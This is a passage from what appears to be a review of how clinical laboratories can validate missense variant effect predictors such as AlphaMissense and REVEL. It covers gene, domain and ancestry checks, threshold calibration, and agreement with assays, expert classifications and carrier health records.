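FuncVEP still depends partly on clinical and population data. Of its 9,199 neutral training variants, 6,641 had no experimental data. Kayaalp and colleagues took these from gnomAD, presumed them harmless, and excluded them from all tests of the predictor. The version with all inputs, which they recommend for clinical use, relies most heavily on scores from predictors trained on clinical labels.

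That version also produced the headline result, leaving 2% of variants in the middle of the uncertain range after calibration, compared with 11% for AlphaMissense. But Kayaalp and colleagues set the thresholds on ClinVar variants and then compared the predictors on ClinVar variants from the same month. The version without other predictors as inputs left 13% in that middle range, slightly worse than AlphaMissense.

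The benchmark closest to the case of the girl with seizures uses new mutations in children with neurodevelopmental disorders. The best models, including FuncVEP, reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 on it. Their true AUROC is probably higher, because the benchmark counts every new mutation in an affected child as harmful and some are not.

A laboratory can apply the same principles on a small scale by collecting variants that were first classified after the predictor's training data closed and, following the release guidelines, leaving out any at positions that the developers used. It makes sense also to keep only classifications that would stand without PP3 or BP4. Gunning, Fryer and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing performance of pathogenicity predictors using clinically relevant variant datasets*, took one test set from public databases and a second from diagnostic and research sequencing,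 which is a good model for a laboratory with enough past cases.

Common variants should also be removed from the test set, since a patient's unexplained variant is nearly always rare. *VEPerform*, a paper on a web tool for testing predictors gene by gene, recommends this because some predictors recognise common benign variants much more easily than rare ones. Rastogi and colleagues saw this effect in BayesDel, where the version that uses allele frequency did better than the version without it on the full test but worse on the rarest benign variants.

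### Check each gene

A predictor that does well on average can still fail in a particular gene. *Understanding the heterogeneous performance of variant effect predictors across human protein-coding genes* describes large differences in performance between genes, and notes that it is hard to tell whether a predictor works in a gene with few or no known pathogenic variants.

Testing on only a few variants can also make a predictor look more reliable than it is. If a laboratory finds ten known benign variants in a gene and the predictor flags none of them, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence.

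Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, studied how to calibrate REVEL, AlphaMissense and MutPred2 across 2,769 disease genes. For 132 genes, they had enough known variants to calibrate at least one predictor on the gene alone. Calibration requires an estimate of the share of the gene's rare missense variants that are harmful, and a curve that turns scores into probabilities.

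They estimated the share by matching known pathogenic variants with gnomAD ones, as in the genome-wide calibration. It ranged from almost zero to 32% across 648 genes, with a median of 5%, so the genome-wide figure of 4.41% is reasonable for a typical gene but badly wrong for some. For the curve, they compared 11 methods on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, and picked the best one for each gene's number and mix of known variants. They counted a calibration as successful if it was off by no more than one evidence point on average.

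The 132 genes are only about 3% of disease genes, but laboratories test them heavily. Their median number of missense VUS in ClinVar is 565, compared with 28 for a typical disease gene.

For the other 2,637 genes, Chen and colleagues pooled variants by protein domain. A domain is a stretch of a protein that forms a distinct unit, and related domains occur in many proteins. They grouped 11,565 domains by the spread of a predictor's scores and calibrated the predictor separately for each group. In the protein encoded by *COL12A1*, for example, REVEL tends to score variants in fibronectin domains low and those in collagen domains high, so the same score means something different in each. With thresholds fitted to the collagen group, the number of possible variants that received no evidence fell from 7,707 to 1,445.

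Together, the gene and domain thresholds gave evidence to 10.6% more variants on average than genome-wide thresholds did. The average conceals large differences between the predictors:

| Predictor | Change in variants given evidence | Accuracy with genome-wide thresholds | Accuracy with gene and domain thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | +8.5% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AlphaMissense | +23.6% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
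| MutPred2 | −0.3% | 0.74 | 0.71 |

So a laboratory that uses AlphaMissense has good reason to switch thresholds, while one that uses MutPred2 would lose a little accuracy overall.

*MSH2* is the clearest example of why predictors should be checked gene by gene. Harmful variants in this gene cause Lynch syndrome, an inherited tendency to bowel and some other cancers. REVEL scores are high throughout *MSH2*, for benign variants as well as pathogenic ones, so the genome-wide thresholds give some benign variants evidence of harm. Those thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of the gene's known variants, compared with 93% for thresholds fitted to *MSH2*. The difference could be serious for a patient with a harmless variant, because a few undeserved points mean that less further evidence is needed to classify the variant as "likely pathogenic".

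Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, examined the *MSH2* thresholds as part of a classification workflow for 40 genes, using health records from All of Us, a large US research cohort. If the benign evidence is right, carriers of variants given that evidence should have the same odds of cancer as everyone else, an odds ratio of 1. The ratio was 0.98 with the gene's own thresholds and 1.61 with the genome-wide ones. Tejura and colleagues count this in favour of the gene-specific method, but the 95% interval for the second estimate runs from 0.69 to 3.78, which includes both 1 and 0.98. The cohort is therefore too small to show which thresholds are better, and the case for the *MSH2* thresholds depends on the known variants.

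The 10.6% figure does not reflect a drawback of the domain thresholds. With REVEL, they gave benign evidence to more of the known benign variants. But the share of known pathogenic variants that received pathogenic evidence fell by 11.4 percentage points, and the share that received benign evidence rose by 3.2 points. A laboratory that adopts these thresholds will raise fewer false alarms but wrongly discount a few more harmful variants. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the laboratory does with a low score.

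Most of these comparisons rely on ClinVar labels, which may themselves be partly based on predictors, so Chen and colleagues also used 787 variants in 23 genes for which ClinGen's expert panels had recorded every piece of evidence. When they replaced the panels' predictive evidence with their own gene-specific REVEL points and recalculated the totals, the number of VUS fell from 135 to 103, and no variant switched between the pathogenic and benign sides. On variants that the panels could classify without any prediction, the domain thresholds did about as well as the genome-wide ones, and better in 7 of 14 genes. The evidence for gene-specific thresholds is stronger than the evidence for domain thresholds.

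Chen and colleagues have put the thresholds on a public website, PredictMD. For each gene it tests, it makes sense for a laboratory to look first for an expert panel's rule, then for a gene-specific calibration, and to use domain or genome-wide thresholds only if it finds neither. ClinGen allows this but does not require it. A laboratory that has to use domain or genome-wide thresholds can run the gene's known benign variants through the predictor in an afternoon, a check that would have exposed the problem in *MSH2*.

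### Check each ancestry group

Laboratories have good reason to suspect that predictors work less well for patients of non-European ancestry, because the databases used to train and calibrate them contain mostly data from people of European ancestry. Genetic risk scores for common diseases, also built mostly from European data, are often less accurate in other groups. Dawood, Coyote-Maestas, Gallego Romero and colleagues (2024) found more variants of uncertain significance (VUS) in people of non-European ancestry, and found that predictor evidence affected variant classifications unequally across ancestry groups.

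*Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* (Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test. The researchers used exome sequences, which cover the protein-coding parts of the genome, from 425,978 UK Biobank participants in six ancestry groups. Across 4,780 genes, most of them linked to disease, they found an average of 161 rare missense variants in people of African ancestry and 94 in people of European ancestry.

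The researchers then scored the variants with REVEL, MutPred2 and AlphaMissense and converted the scores into evidence points. People in every ancestry group had an average of 1.6 to 1.8 variants with strong evidence of harm. The extra variants in people of African ancestry mostly had benign evidence or none. They averaged 34.9 variants that earned no points, compared with 22.3 for Admixed American participants. A predictor that works equally well for everyone can still leave some groups with more variants to resolve by other means.

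Hoffing and colleagues compared the predictors' accuracy across ancestry groups, using known pathogenic and benign variants from ClinVar and HGMD. Neither database records ancestry, so they assigned each variant to every group in which gnomAD had recorded it. At first the predictors seemed to do better for Europeans, and nearly all of the 15 comparisons with other groups were statistically significant. When they compared only variants of similar frequency, 5 of 42 comparisons were significant, and the differences were small.

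For example, suppose a predictor classifies 95% of very rare variants correctly and 80% of somewhat more common ones, in every group. If 80% of the European test variants are very rare, its accuracy there is 92%. If only 40% of another group's variants are very rare, its accuracy there is 86%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the mix of variants. Europeans do have more very rare variants in such data, because researchers have sequenced far more Europeans.

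Hoffing and colleagues conclude that laboratories can use these predictors across populations. That seems right as a default, but I have some reservations. gnomAD estimates frequencies less accurately for smaller groups, so some variants may have been put in the wrong frequency band. A variant seen in several populations was counted in each, which makes real differences between populations harder to detect. AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks pathogenic variants above benign ones, so a predictor could rank variants equally well in two groups even if a given threshold meant different odds of pathogenicity in each.

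*Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* (Zhou, Gheybi and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result from a much smaller study. The researchers ran 54 tools on variants from 50 Southern African and 50 European men with advanced prostate cancer. When software assigned the labels using the ACMG/AMP criteria, the tools identified 66% of the African men's pathogenic variants and 71% of the European men's. With ClinVar labels, they identified 77% of the African men's and 74% of the European men's, a difference that could be due to chance.

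Only 39 pathogenic ClinVar variants came from the African men, and Zhou and colleagues used the tools' default cut-offs, which laboratories should no longer use for PP3. Still, REVEL was among the tools that did best for the European men only, which is relevant to a laboratory in southern Africa that has chosen it.

A third comparison used people's traits in place of clinical labels. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* ranked predictors in UK Biobank, where over 90% of participants have European ancestry, and in All of Us, where more than half identify as racial or ethnic minorities. AlphaMissense ranked first in both, and the overall order was similar. The comparison helps with choosing a predictor but does not test the thresholds.

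These studies do not show how well a predictor works for a laboratory's own patients. As a simple check, the laboratory can count how many variants per patient fall into each evidence range, separately for each ancestry group. It would need to investigate any group with far more than about two strong results per person in disease genes. Any comparison of accuracy should first match variants by frequency. ClinGen's thresholds do not depend on ancestry, and current evidence gives no reason to introduce ones that do.

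### Check that the disease mechanism fits

Many harmful variants stop a protein from working, which geneticists call loss of function. Gain-of-function variants instead make the protein too active or give it a new activity. Dominant-negative variants produce a faulty protein that also interferes with the normal copies, for instance by joining them in a complex that then fails.

Badonyi and Marsh (2025) note in *Prevalence of loss-of-function, gain-of-function and dominant-negative mechanisms* that predictors tend to do less well on gain-of-function and dominant-negative variants. Loss-of-function variants usually destabilise the protein badly and are scattered throughout its structure. The other two kinds have milder structural effects and cluster at a few important sites, so they look less damaging.

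Badonyi and Marsh estimated that these mechanisms account for 48% of the diseases linked to dominant genes, where one altered copy is enough to cause illness. Among dominant genes linked to several diseases, 43% cause one disease through loss of function and another through a different mechanism.

The right treatment can depend on how a variant changes the protein's function. In the sodium channel gene *SCN1A*, gain-of-function variants cause an epilepsy that responds to drugs that block the channel. Loss of one working copy causes Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy for which researchers are developing gene replacement. If the girl with seizures had an *SCN1A* variant, her doctors could not tell from a REVEL score of 0.95 whether it caused a gain or a loss of function. They could not tell from FuncVEP either, because it only sorts variants into damaging and neutral.

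Badonyi and Marsh's own score addresses mechanism by using how severely a set of variants destabilises the protein and how tightly they cluster. It separated loss of function from the other mechanisms with about 71% accuracy in genes linked to a single disease. But it needs a group of variants that cause the same disease, so it can help a laboratory understand a gene but cannot settle how to interpret one patient's variant. Training data are also an obstacle. *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?* describes the labels in clinical databases as inconsistent, though models trained on them still separate gain from loss of function fairly well.

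The most dangerous error is probably a falsely low score, because under the interim advice on BP4 a low enough score alone can justify classifying a variant as likely benign. In a gene where overactivity causes disease, a mild-looking change at a regulatory site might score that low and still be the cause.

A cautious laboratory would find out how variants in each gene cause disease, then check that known pathogenic variants with that mechanism score high. If they don't, it should give no benign points for low scores in that gene. This advice is an inference, because the genome-wide thresholds do not distinguish between mechanisms.

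Splicing needs a similar check. Chen and colleagues removed variants with a predicted splicing effect before they calibrated the missense predictors, so their thresholds do not account for splicing effects. A low missense score should not reassure anyone until a splicing tool has also scored the variant.

### Fix the tool, the version and the threshold

The only part of this step with a clear published basis is the rule that a laboratory should choose its predictor before seeing any scores. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the best predictor differs between genes and even between regions of one gene, but a laboratory can still follow the rule by writing down its choice for every gene in advance. It should not choose each gene's predictor by comparing performance on a handful of known variants, because with three predictors and ten variants, one may perform best just by chance.

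A laboratory may use a predictor to filter a long list of variants or to supply evidence for a classification, and the two uses need different settings. A filter must not discard the harmful variant, while evidence for a report must not raise false alarms. Rastogi and colleagues found that the predictor MISTIC did well when they allowed few false alarms and poorly when it had to catch nearly every pathogenic variant. One version of PolyPhen-2 showed the opposite pattern.

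The written procedure also has to specify which score to use. *Variant Effect Predictors* notes that downloadable scores may follow different versions of the reference genome and different systems for naming proteins. Chen and colleagues had trouble combining three predictors because MutPred2's files lacked genome positions and REVEL's lacked protein positions. A variant may also have several scores, one for each version of the protein. Rastogi and colleagues used the score that predicted the most harm, which is reasonable for a benchmark. A laboratory that does the same in patient care may assign stronger evidence than the calibration supports, so it should choose among scores by the same rule as the calibration.

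Predictors don't score every variant. EVE, for example, had no score for 37% of the variants in Rastogi and colleagues' test. Most predictors did better on the variants that every tool could score, which suggests that the missing scores tend to be for harder variants. The simplest rule is that a missing score earns no points. Using a second predictor whenever the first has no score brings back the choice between predictors that the laboratory meant to rule out.

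Updates can unintentionally change a patient's result. Thresholds are specific to the version of the predictor they were calibrated on, so a new release with the same name may need new ones. Gene-specific thresholds can shift even when the predictor stays the same, because they depend on the known variants available at the time. Chen and colleagues used ClinVar's January 2025 release, and a later release would give somewhat different thresholds. Predictors can also become unusable, and Livesey and Marsh had to drop three from their comparison because nobody could run them any more.

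As a safeguard, a laboratory can keep a fixed set of a few hundred variants with their scores and evidence points, though ClinGen does not prescribe this. After every update to the predictor, the annotation software or the thresholds, it reruns the set and lists the variants whose points have changed. If the changes come from a new genome version or a different choice of protein, the laboratory can correct the settings. If the predictor itself has changed, the laboratory should go back to the old version until it has repeated the earlier checks. It then needs to search its past reports for patients whose variants would now fall into a different class, which is only possible if it stored the score and version with each report.

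## How well do predictions agree with patients' records and laboratory experiments?

Moving from the 2015 rule on predictions to ClinGen's calibrated thresholds changes few of a laboratory's uncertain results. In *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children measured the effect on 7,221 missense variants from their own patients. The variants came from seven clinical data sets, one from exome and genome sequencing and the others from gene panels for kidney disease, hearing loss, autoinflammatory disease, connective tissue disorders, Noonan syndrome and hereditary spastic paraplegia. The laboratory had classified 5,742 of the variants, about 80%, as variants of uncertain significance (VUS).

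The researchers took variants to which a curator had applied PP3 or BP4 and replaced that code with the strength the variant's score earned under ClinGen's thresholds. They kept the rest of the evidence and reclassified the variants under the 2015 rules. They did this with each of eight predictors, and the median share of VUS that changed class was 5%. The share was about 7% with VARITY, whose training data include laboratory experiments. It was 5–6% with REVEL, BayesDel, VEST4 and AlphaMissense, 4% with ESM1b, 3% with SIFT and 1% with PolyPhen-2.

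No VUS became pathogenic. Two strong pieces of evidence are enough for that class, so a VUS that already had one strong piece would have become pathogenic if it also had a top-scoring prediction. Such variants must be very rare among those the laboratory reports. Six VUS became benign, all on the hearing loss panel, five because of a VARITY score and one because of a REVEL score.

For comparison, the researchers removed PP3 and BP4 from the original classifications, and about 6% of VUS changed class, so the old codes, at their weakest grade, already affected classification about as much as the upgrade does.

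The direction of the changes depended on the test. In the exome and genome set, only about 3% of VUS were reclassified, but 84% of those moved to likely pathogenic. On the autoinflammatory panel, 17% of the reclassified variants moved to likely pathogenic and the rest moved toward benign. The Noonan panel had the largest share of VUS reclassified, 10%, and on average more than half of those were in one gene, *NF1*. Harmful *NF1* variants may really be common among patients already suspected of having Noonan syndrome. The predictors may also overrate damage in that gene, as REVEL does in *MSH2*. The Toronto researchers raise both possibilities, but a count of reclassified variants cannot distinguish between them.

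The predictors rarely contradicted each other. In 64% of the 196 comparisons, each between two predictors on one data set, the pair agreed on every reclassified variant. VARITY was the exception, with a median agreement of 91%. These percentages appear to cover only variants that both predictors reclassified, so a variant that REVEL reclassified and ESM1b did not is not counted as a disagreement. A laboratory's choice of predictor therefore still affects which patients get a new result.

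### How much evidence one patient's genome produces

After ClinGen published its thresholds, some users complained that too many variants were reaching the strong grade. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked this by using BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4 to score variants in the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The median was about 8,800 missense variants per person. Of these, 321 had a population frequency of 1% or less, and about 75 of the 321 were in one of 3,424 known disease genes.

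Of those 75 variants, a median of one reached strong evidence of harm, three to five reached moderate evidence and another three to five reached supporting evidence. Between 41 and 49 had evidence of being harmless, and about 18 had no evidence either way. No one had more than four variants in the strong range. REVEL had no score for a median of ten variants per person.

Most of the high scores were in genes for recessive diseases, where a single damaging variant makes a person a healthy carrier. People had an average of 2.6 to 4.1 variants with moderate or strong evidence in genes that cause only recessive disease, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 in genes that cause only dominant disease. A curator using one predictor would therefore usually have about one such variant per patient to consider in genes for dominant disease.

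Between 54% and 72% of the variants in the strong range had a ClinVar entry, depending on the predictor. Of those with an entry, 12–29% were classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 7–10% were benign or likely benign, and the rest were uncertain or had conflicting classifications. The researchers take the low share of benign entries as a sign that strong scores seldom lead to a false diagnosis. That is reasonable, but most of these variants have no settled classification, and the study did not check which variants had caused the patients' illnesses.

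The researchers also applied the thresholds to every protein-coding gene, which ClinGen does not recommend. The number of strong results rose about 2.6-fold, but the estimated share of variants that are harmful is only about 1% across the genome, compared with about 4.5% in disease genes. A strong score in a gene with no known disease is therefore much weaker evidence than its label implies.

### What a match with the evidence means

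Neither study tested whether the predictions were right. Researchers test this by comparing predictions with expert classifications, laboratory measurements, or the health of people who carry the variants.

A predictor that agrees with the experts has done so using some of the same information. Both consider how little a position has changed during evolution, and some expert classifications rest partly on a predictor's score, so the circularity problem arises here too.

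Agreement with an experiment is more independent evidence than agreement with patients' records, but it shows only that the variant changes what the experiment measures, such as how fast yeast cells grow. Whether a person falls ill also depends on age, other genes, chance and whether the disease arises from the function that the experiment measured.

A variant can damage a protein without causing disease. According to the review *Making sense of missense*, variants in the gene *CPA1* can cause pancreatitis if they give its protein a harmful new effect, but are usually harmless if they merely stop the protein working. AlphaMissense often rated variants that reduced the protein's normal activity as pathogenic. These variants did damage the protein, and a laboratory experiment measuring that activity would have agreed with the predictions, but they would usually not explain a patient's pancreatitis.

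### Comparisons with expert classifications

*Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* compared AlphaMissense's default categories with the classifications of 5,845 variants in Mastermind, a database of published genetic evidence. They agreed on 1,887 variants (32%). Agreement was low mostly because of variants that the experts had classified as VUS.

| Expert classification | Variants | AlphaMissense: pathogenic | AlphaMissense: ambiguous | AlphaMissense: benign |
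|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic or likely pathogenic | 1,576 | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| VUS | 4,085 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Benign or likely benign | 184 | 21% | 7% | 72% |

Two of the rows were calculated by subtraction from the published totals. AlphaMissense agreed with the classification for 84% of clearly classified variants. It was wrong more often on benign variants, calling about a fifth of them pathogenic, although only 184 variants were benign.

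The middle row matters most to a laboratory. AlphaMissense's default categories gave a definite answer for 90% of the VUS, while in Toronto its calibrated scores settled only 5–6%. The default categories show whether a variant is more likely pathogenic or benign for nearly every variant, but a classification requires much more certainty. Variants that reach the published literature are also more likely to be pathogenic than a typical VUS, so the 60% can't be used to estimate how many of a laboratory's own VUS will turn out to be pathogenic.

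A smaller study from a neuromuscular clinic, *AlphaMissense prediction for the evaluation of missense variants in the diagnostic setting*, examined 66 variants from 58 patients, about half of whom had muscle disease. Clinicians and geneticists had classified 45 of the variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. AlphaMissense's predictions agreed for 31 of these (69%), while ten were ambiguous and four were benign. With so few variants, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. A curator who dismissed every variant predicted to be benign would have missed four of the 45 likely diagnoses.

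The choice of reference database can change the result. In *Analysis of AlphaMissense data in different protein groups and structural context*, AlphaMissense performed consistently across most kinds of protein, with a Matthews correlation above 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On *CFTR*, the cystic fibrosis gene, it did worse against ClinVar but well against CFTR2, a database devoted to that gene. Another group had rated AlphaMissense less favourably on *CFTR*. The difference probably arose because the newer analysis left out variants with unknown consequences and those that AlphaMissense called ambiguous. Laboratories cannot leave out difficult variants, so the less favourable result may be closer to what they would see.

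### Comparisons with laboratory experiments

Multiplexed assays let scientists test thousands of variants of one protein in a single experiment. In *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact*, Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023) compared such data with predictions from AlphaMissense and 38 other programs. They found that AlphaMissense matched the assay data more closely than earlier programs did.

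*Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* (Livesey and Marsh, 2026) compared ten leading predictors with 99 sets of laboratory assay measurements covering 40 human proteins. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the predictors had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another and 0.43 with the assays. Different assays of the same protein correlated at 0.61. Several predictors may therefore agree about a variant because they make the same errors.

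Predictors rate changes at well-conserved positions and inside the folded protein as more damaging than assays do. They rate changes on the surface and in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape and are less conserved, as less damaging. Assays aren't always the better guide to whether a variant causes disease. Those that measured a protein's specific activity separated pathogenic from presumed benign variants about as well as the best predictors, but assays of stability, binding, cell growth or transport within the cell did worse at the median than every predictor.

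Livesey and Marsh then looked at 3,637 variants with clear ClinVar classifications. For 27% of the pathogenic variants and 30% of the benign ones, at least one assay and one group of predictors differed by more than one standard deviation. They investigated the following cases of strong disagreement.

| Variant | ClinVar | Predictors | Assay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BRCA1* A1823S, A1823T and D1818G | Pathogenic | Mild, in nearly all | Damaging, but only when scientists edited the gene in its natural place | The variants disrupt splicing |
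| *SNCA* A53T (Parkinson's disease) | Pathogenic | Mild, in those that use no human data | Near average | The disease-causing amino acid is common at this position in related proteins |
| *MTHFR* Y506D and P572L | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic | Damaging | Mild | Noise, or a difference between yeast and human cells |
| *CARD11* C49Y | Pathogenic | Damaging | Mild | The variant makes the protein overactive, which helped the test cells grow |
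| *MSH2* S612P | Likely benign | Damaging | Mild | The ClinVar classification rests partly on the assay |

Other measurements support the predictions for the two *MTHFR* variants. A patient with Y506D on one copy of the gene and a partial duplication on the other had 8.1% of normal enzyme activity, and P572L left about 3% of normal activity in a human cell system. The *MSH2* variant remains unresolved. It puts a proline into a helix, which usually disrupts the helix, and six other changes in the same helix are pathogenic. The ClinVar entry relies on the same experiment as the assay, so it is not independent evidence.

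### BRCA1, BRCA2 and other named genes

The best thresholds for *BRCA1* differ a great deal from the genome-wide ones. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* chose AlphaMissense cut-offs of 0.65 or lower for benign and 0.75 or higher for pathogenic, to balance the strength of the evidence against the number of variants left undecided. Scores in the pathogenic range multiplied the odds of pathogenicity by about 7, and scores in the benign range divided them by about 7.5, which are both moderate evidence. Only 78 of 1,519 variants (5%) fell between the two cut-offs.

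A *BRCA1* variant with a score of 0.60 would count as evidence of harmlessness under these cut-offs, provide no evidence either way under ClinGen's genome-wide thresholds, and be "likely pathogenic" in Google DeepMind's own categories. The researchers tuned the cut-offs for this gene on the same variants they then counted, so the figures may be somewhat too favourable.

ClinGen's expert panel for *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* prefers the predictor BayesDel. *Using AI-predicted protein structures as a reference to predict loss-of-function activity* found that AlphaMissense and MetaRNN were significantly better than BayesDel at predicting which variants stop four breast cancer genes from working: *BRCA1*, *BRCA2*, *PALB2* and *RAD51C*. The comparison covered only the ordered regions of the proteins. MetaRNN uses many older predictors as inputs, so circularity may inflate its result.

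Two groups used genome editing to make nearly every possible single-letter change in an important region of *BRCA2*, one in human cells and the other in mouse stem cells. Their results conflicted for 1,052 of the 6,208 variants they had in common (16.9%). *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared both sets of results with 24 years of patient records at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul.

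Of 14,821 people tested there, 526 carried one or more of 88 variants that both groups had measured. The experiments disagreed on 13 of these variants. The human-cell results clearly contradicted the clinical classification for two of the 13, and the mouse-cell results did so for three, too small a difference to favour either method. Each method made at least one clear error. The mouse-cell experiment rated a variant that cuts the protein short as harmless, although the histories of nine patients who carried it put the probability that it was pathogenic at 99.9%. The human-cell experiment rated a different variant as damaging, although the records of five carriers put that probability at 0.1%.

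Where the experiments agreed, Shin and colleagues reclassified 27 of 29 VUS, 24 as likely benign and three as likely pathogenic. Their list of evidence codes also allows a small check on the predictions. Both experiments found no damage in any of the 17 variants predicted to be harmless (BP4), but they found damage in only four of the eight predicted to be harmful (PP3). Eight is a tiny sample, and a few of the 29 were not missense variants, but the results suggest that in this gene a prediction of harm needs confirmation more than a prediction of harmlessness does.

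One of the four false alarms, A2683P, was found in a woman with ovarian cancer. Sequencing her whole genome revealed a pathogenic variant in a different cancer gene, so her diagnosis did not necessarily support the prediction.

AlphaMissense's worst reported failure in a single gene is in *IRF6*, variants of which can cause inherited cleft lip and palate. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* reports tests of 37 human *IRF6* variants in zebrafish that lacked their own copy of the gene. Eighteen variants restored normal development, but AlphaMissense had classified 15 of them as pathogenic, a false positive rate of 83%. It also classified as pathogenic all 19 variants that failed to restore normal development, so it was right on 22 of 37. Classifying every variant as pathogenic would have been right on 19. Some of the 15 could still cause disease in people, because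 a weakened protein may be enough for a zebrafish embryo but not for normal development of the human face, though this probably doesn't explain most of them.

There is less to report for heart genes. Tarnovskaya and Zhorov (2025), in *Predicting the Damaging Potential of Uncharacterized KCNQ1 and KCNE1 Variants*, report that more than 600 of the roughly 1,000 known missense variants in *KCNQ1*, a cause of the heart rhythm disorder long QT syndrome, remain unresolved. To test 26 predictors on enough variants, they pooled 1,750 from the whole family of related potassium channels. An average over that family could hide poor performance on *KCNQ1* itself.

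### Comparisons with disease in carriers

Penetrance can be worked out without following anyone for years. Kayaalp and colleagues use Bayes' theorem:

penetrance = prevalence of the disease × (share of patients who carry the variant ÷ share of the population who carry it)

If a disease affects 1% of people, and 0.5% of patients carry a variant that 0.05% of the population carries, the variant's penetrance is 1% × (0.5 / 0.05), or 10%. The estimate depends heavily on who is studied. Historically, researchers studied families who came to a clinic because several members were ill, which made the risk look too high, as *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans* explains. Biobanks, which collect genetic data and health records from large numbers of volunteers, have the opposite problem. UK Biobank's participants had a median age of 58 and were healthier than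 average, so estimates from it may be slightly low and are of little use for judging the risk of disease in old age.

Even variants predicted to disable a gene completely often cause no recorded disease. In *Reduced Penetrance is Common Among Predicted Loss-of-Function Variants*, Blair and Risch (2025) studied more than 6,000 such variants in about 24,000 carriers with linked health records, covering 91 diseases that arise when one of a gene's two copies stops working. Reduced penetrance, meaning that some carriers do not develop the disease, was widespread and persisted after they allowed for annotation errors, missed diagnoses and incomplete records. They suspect that many of these variants leave the gene partly active. Even a perfect prediction of damage would therefore not be enough to determine whether a healthy carrier will develop the disease.

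*Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* tested 24 predictors on 140 pairings of a gene with a trait in UK Biobank and on 116 of the same pairings in All of Us. For example, one pairing matched rare variants in *LDLR* with LDL cholesterol, and another matched them with use of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. AlphaMissense was best or tied for best in 132 of the 140 pairings in UK Biobank and in 110 of the 116 in All of Us, where REVEL also reached 110. Predictors tied with the leader when the researchers could not distinguish them from it statistically, which happens easily when few people carry the variants. Across all pairings in UK Biobank, AlphaMissense was not significantly better than VARITY.

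The traits are a fairer reference than ClinVar because no developer had trained on them. Some older predictors still had an advantage, because earlier researchers had used those predictors to discover the gene–trait links. AlphaMissense had not been used in that work.

Average results also hide differences between genes. Curtis (2024), in *Assessment of ability of AlphaMissense to identify variants*, compared AlphaMissense with 43 other methods in 18 genes that affect blood lipids, blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. AlphaMissense gave the strongest evidence of association on average but ranked first in only four of the genes.

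Laboratory measurements also agree reasonably well with patients' histories. *Reclassification of BRCA2 Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Saturation Genome Editing* examined 88 such variants found among 15,092 people with breast cancer. Genome editing results classified 15 as damaging and 66 as harmless. Patients with a damaging variant more often had relatives with cancer and more often developed cancer in the other breast. Everyone in the study already had breast cancer, so the results cannot give the risk for a healthy carrier.

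In *BARD1*, another breast cancer gene, 98% of missense variants are VUS. Woo, Casadei and colleagues (2025), in *Saturation genome editing of BARD1 resolves VUS*, found that 13% of them stop the gene from working, nearly all in the protein's three folded regions. They report an excess of damaging variants in two of those regions, the ankyrin repeats and the BRCT domains, among breast cancer patients. Cancer risk may therefore depend on where in the protein the damage occurs, which a single damage score would not show.

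### Estimating penetrance with machine learning

In *Machine learning-based penetrance of genetic variants* (2025), Forrest, Vy and colleagues trained models on the electronic health records of 1,347,298 people to recognise ten diseases. Each model gives a person a score from 0 to 1 based on routine measurements such as blood tests, so a mild or early case can score in the middle. The researchers then scored a separate group of about 29,000 people whose genes had been sequenced. They used the carriers' scores to estimate the penetrance of 1,648 rare variants in 31 genes, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and ancestry.

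The estimates were highest for pathogenic variants, lower for VUS and lowest for benign variants. In the commentary *Phenotype first*, kidney specialists Halbritter and Olinger (2026) note that the estimates correlated only weakly with AlphaMissense scores. They take this as evidence that computational tools alone cannot reliably predict a patient's condition.

Their examples come from polycystic kidney disease. One VUS in the gene *PKD2* had an estimated penetrance of 0.89, and both of its carriers had declining kidney function. Another had an estimate of 0.17, and neither carrier had any kidney disease. But the model's most important inputs were measures of kidney function, so the estimate for the first variant already partly reflected its carriers' declining function. Two carriers are also little evidence for an estimate of 0.89. The kidney model's positive predictive value was about 0.7,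 so roughly three in ten of the people it flagged did not have the disease. It used no scans, although doctors normally diagnose this disease by looking for cysts.

Estimates for the same variant in this group and in UK Biobank correlated only weakly, so a laboratory can't assume that a penetrance figure from one hospital's patients applies to its own patients. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the researchers built the models, says they still plan to track whether people with high-risk variants go on to develop disease. Until they do, the estimates describe only what is already in carriers' records.

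### Tumour variants and patient survival

Tumours acquire variants that the patient did not inherit, and about 80% of those in a large international collection were of unknown significance. Tran, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *AI cancer driver mutation predictions are valid in real-world data*, asked whether predictors built mainly for inherited variants can identify the acquired variants that drive cancer.

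Tran and colleagues first tested the predictors on known cancer-driving variants. AlphaMissense had an AUROC of 0.98 when distinguishing these from inherited variants that are common in the population, but 0.8 when distinguishing them from neutral variants found in tumours, which is much closer to the real task. The other predictors also did worse on the second comparison. The first was too easy because common inherited variants differ from tumour variants in many ways besides being harmless. The predictors were also better at recognising drivers in tumour suppressor genes, which cause cancer when they fail, than in oncogenes, which cause it when they become overactive.

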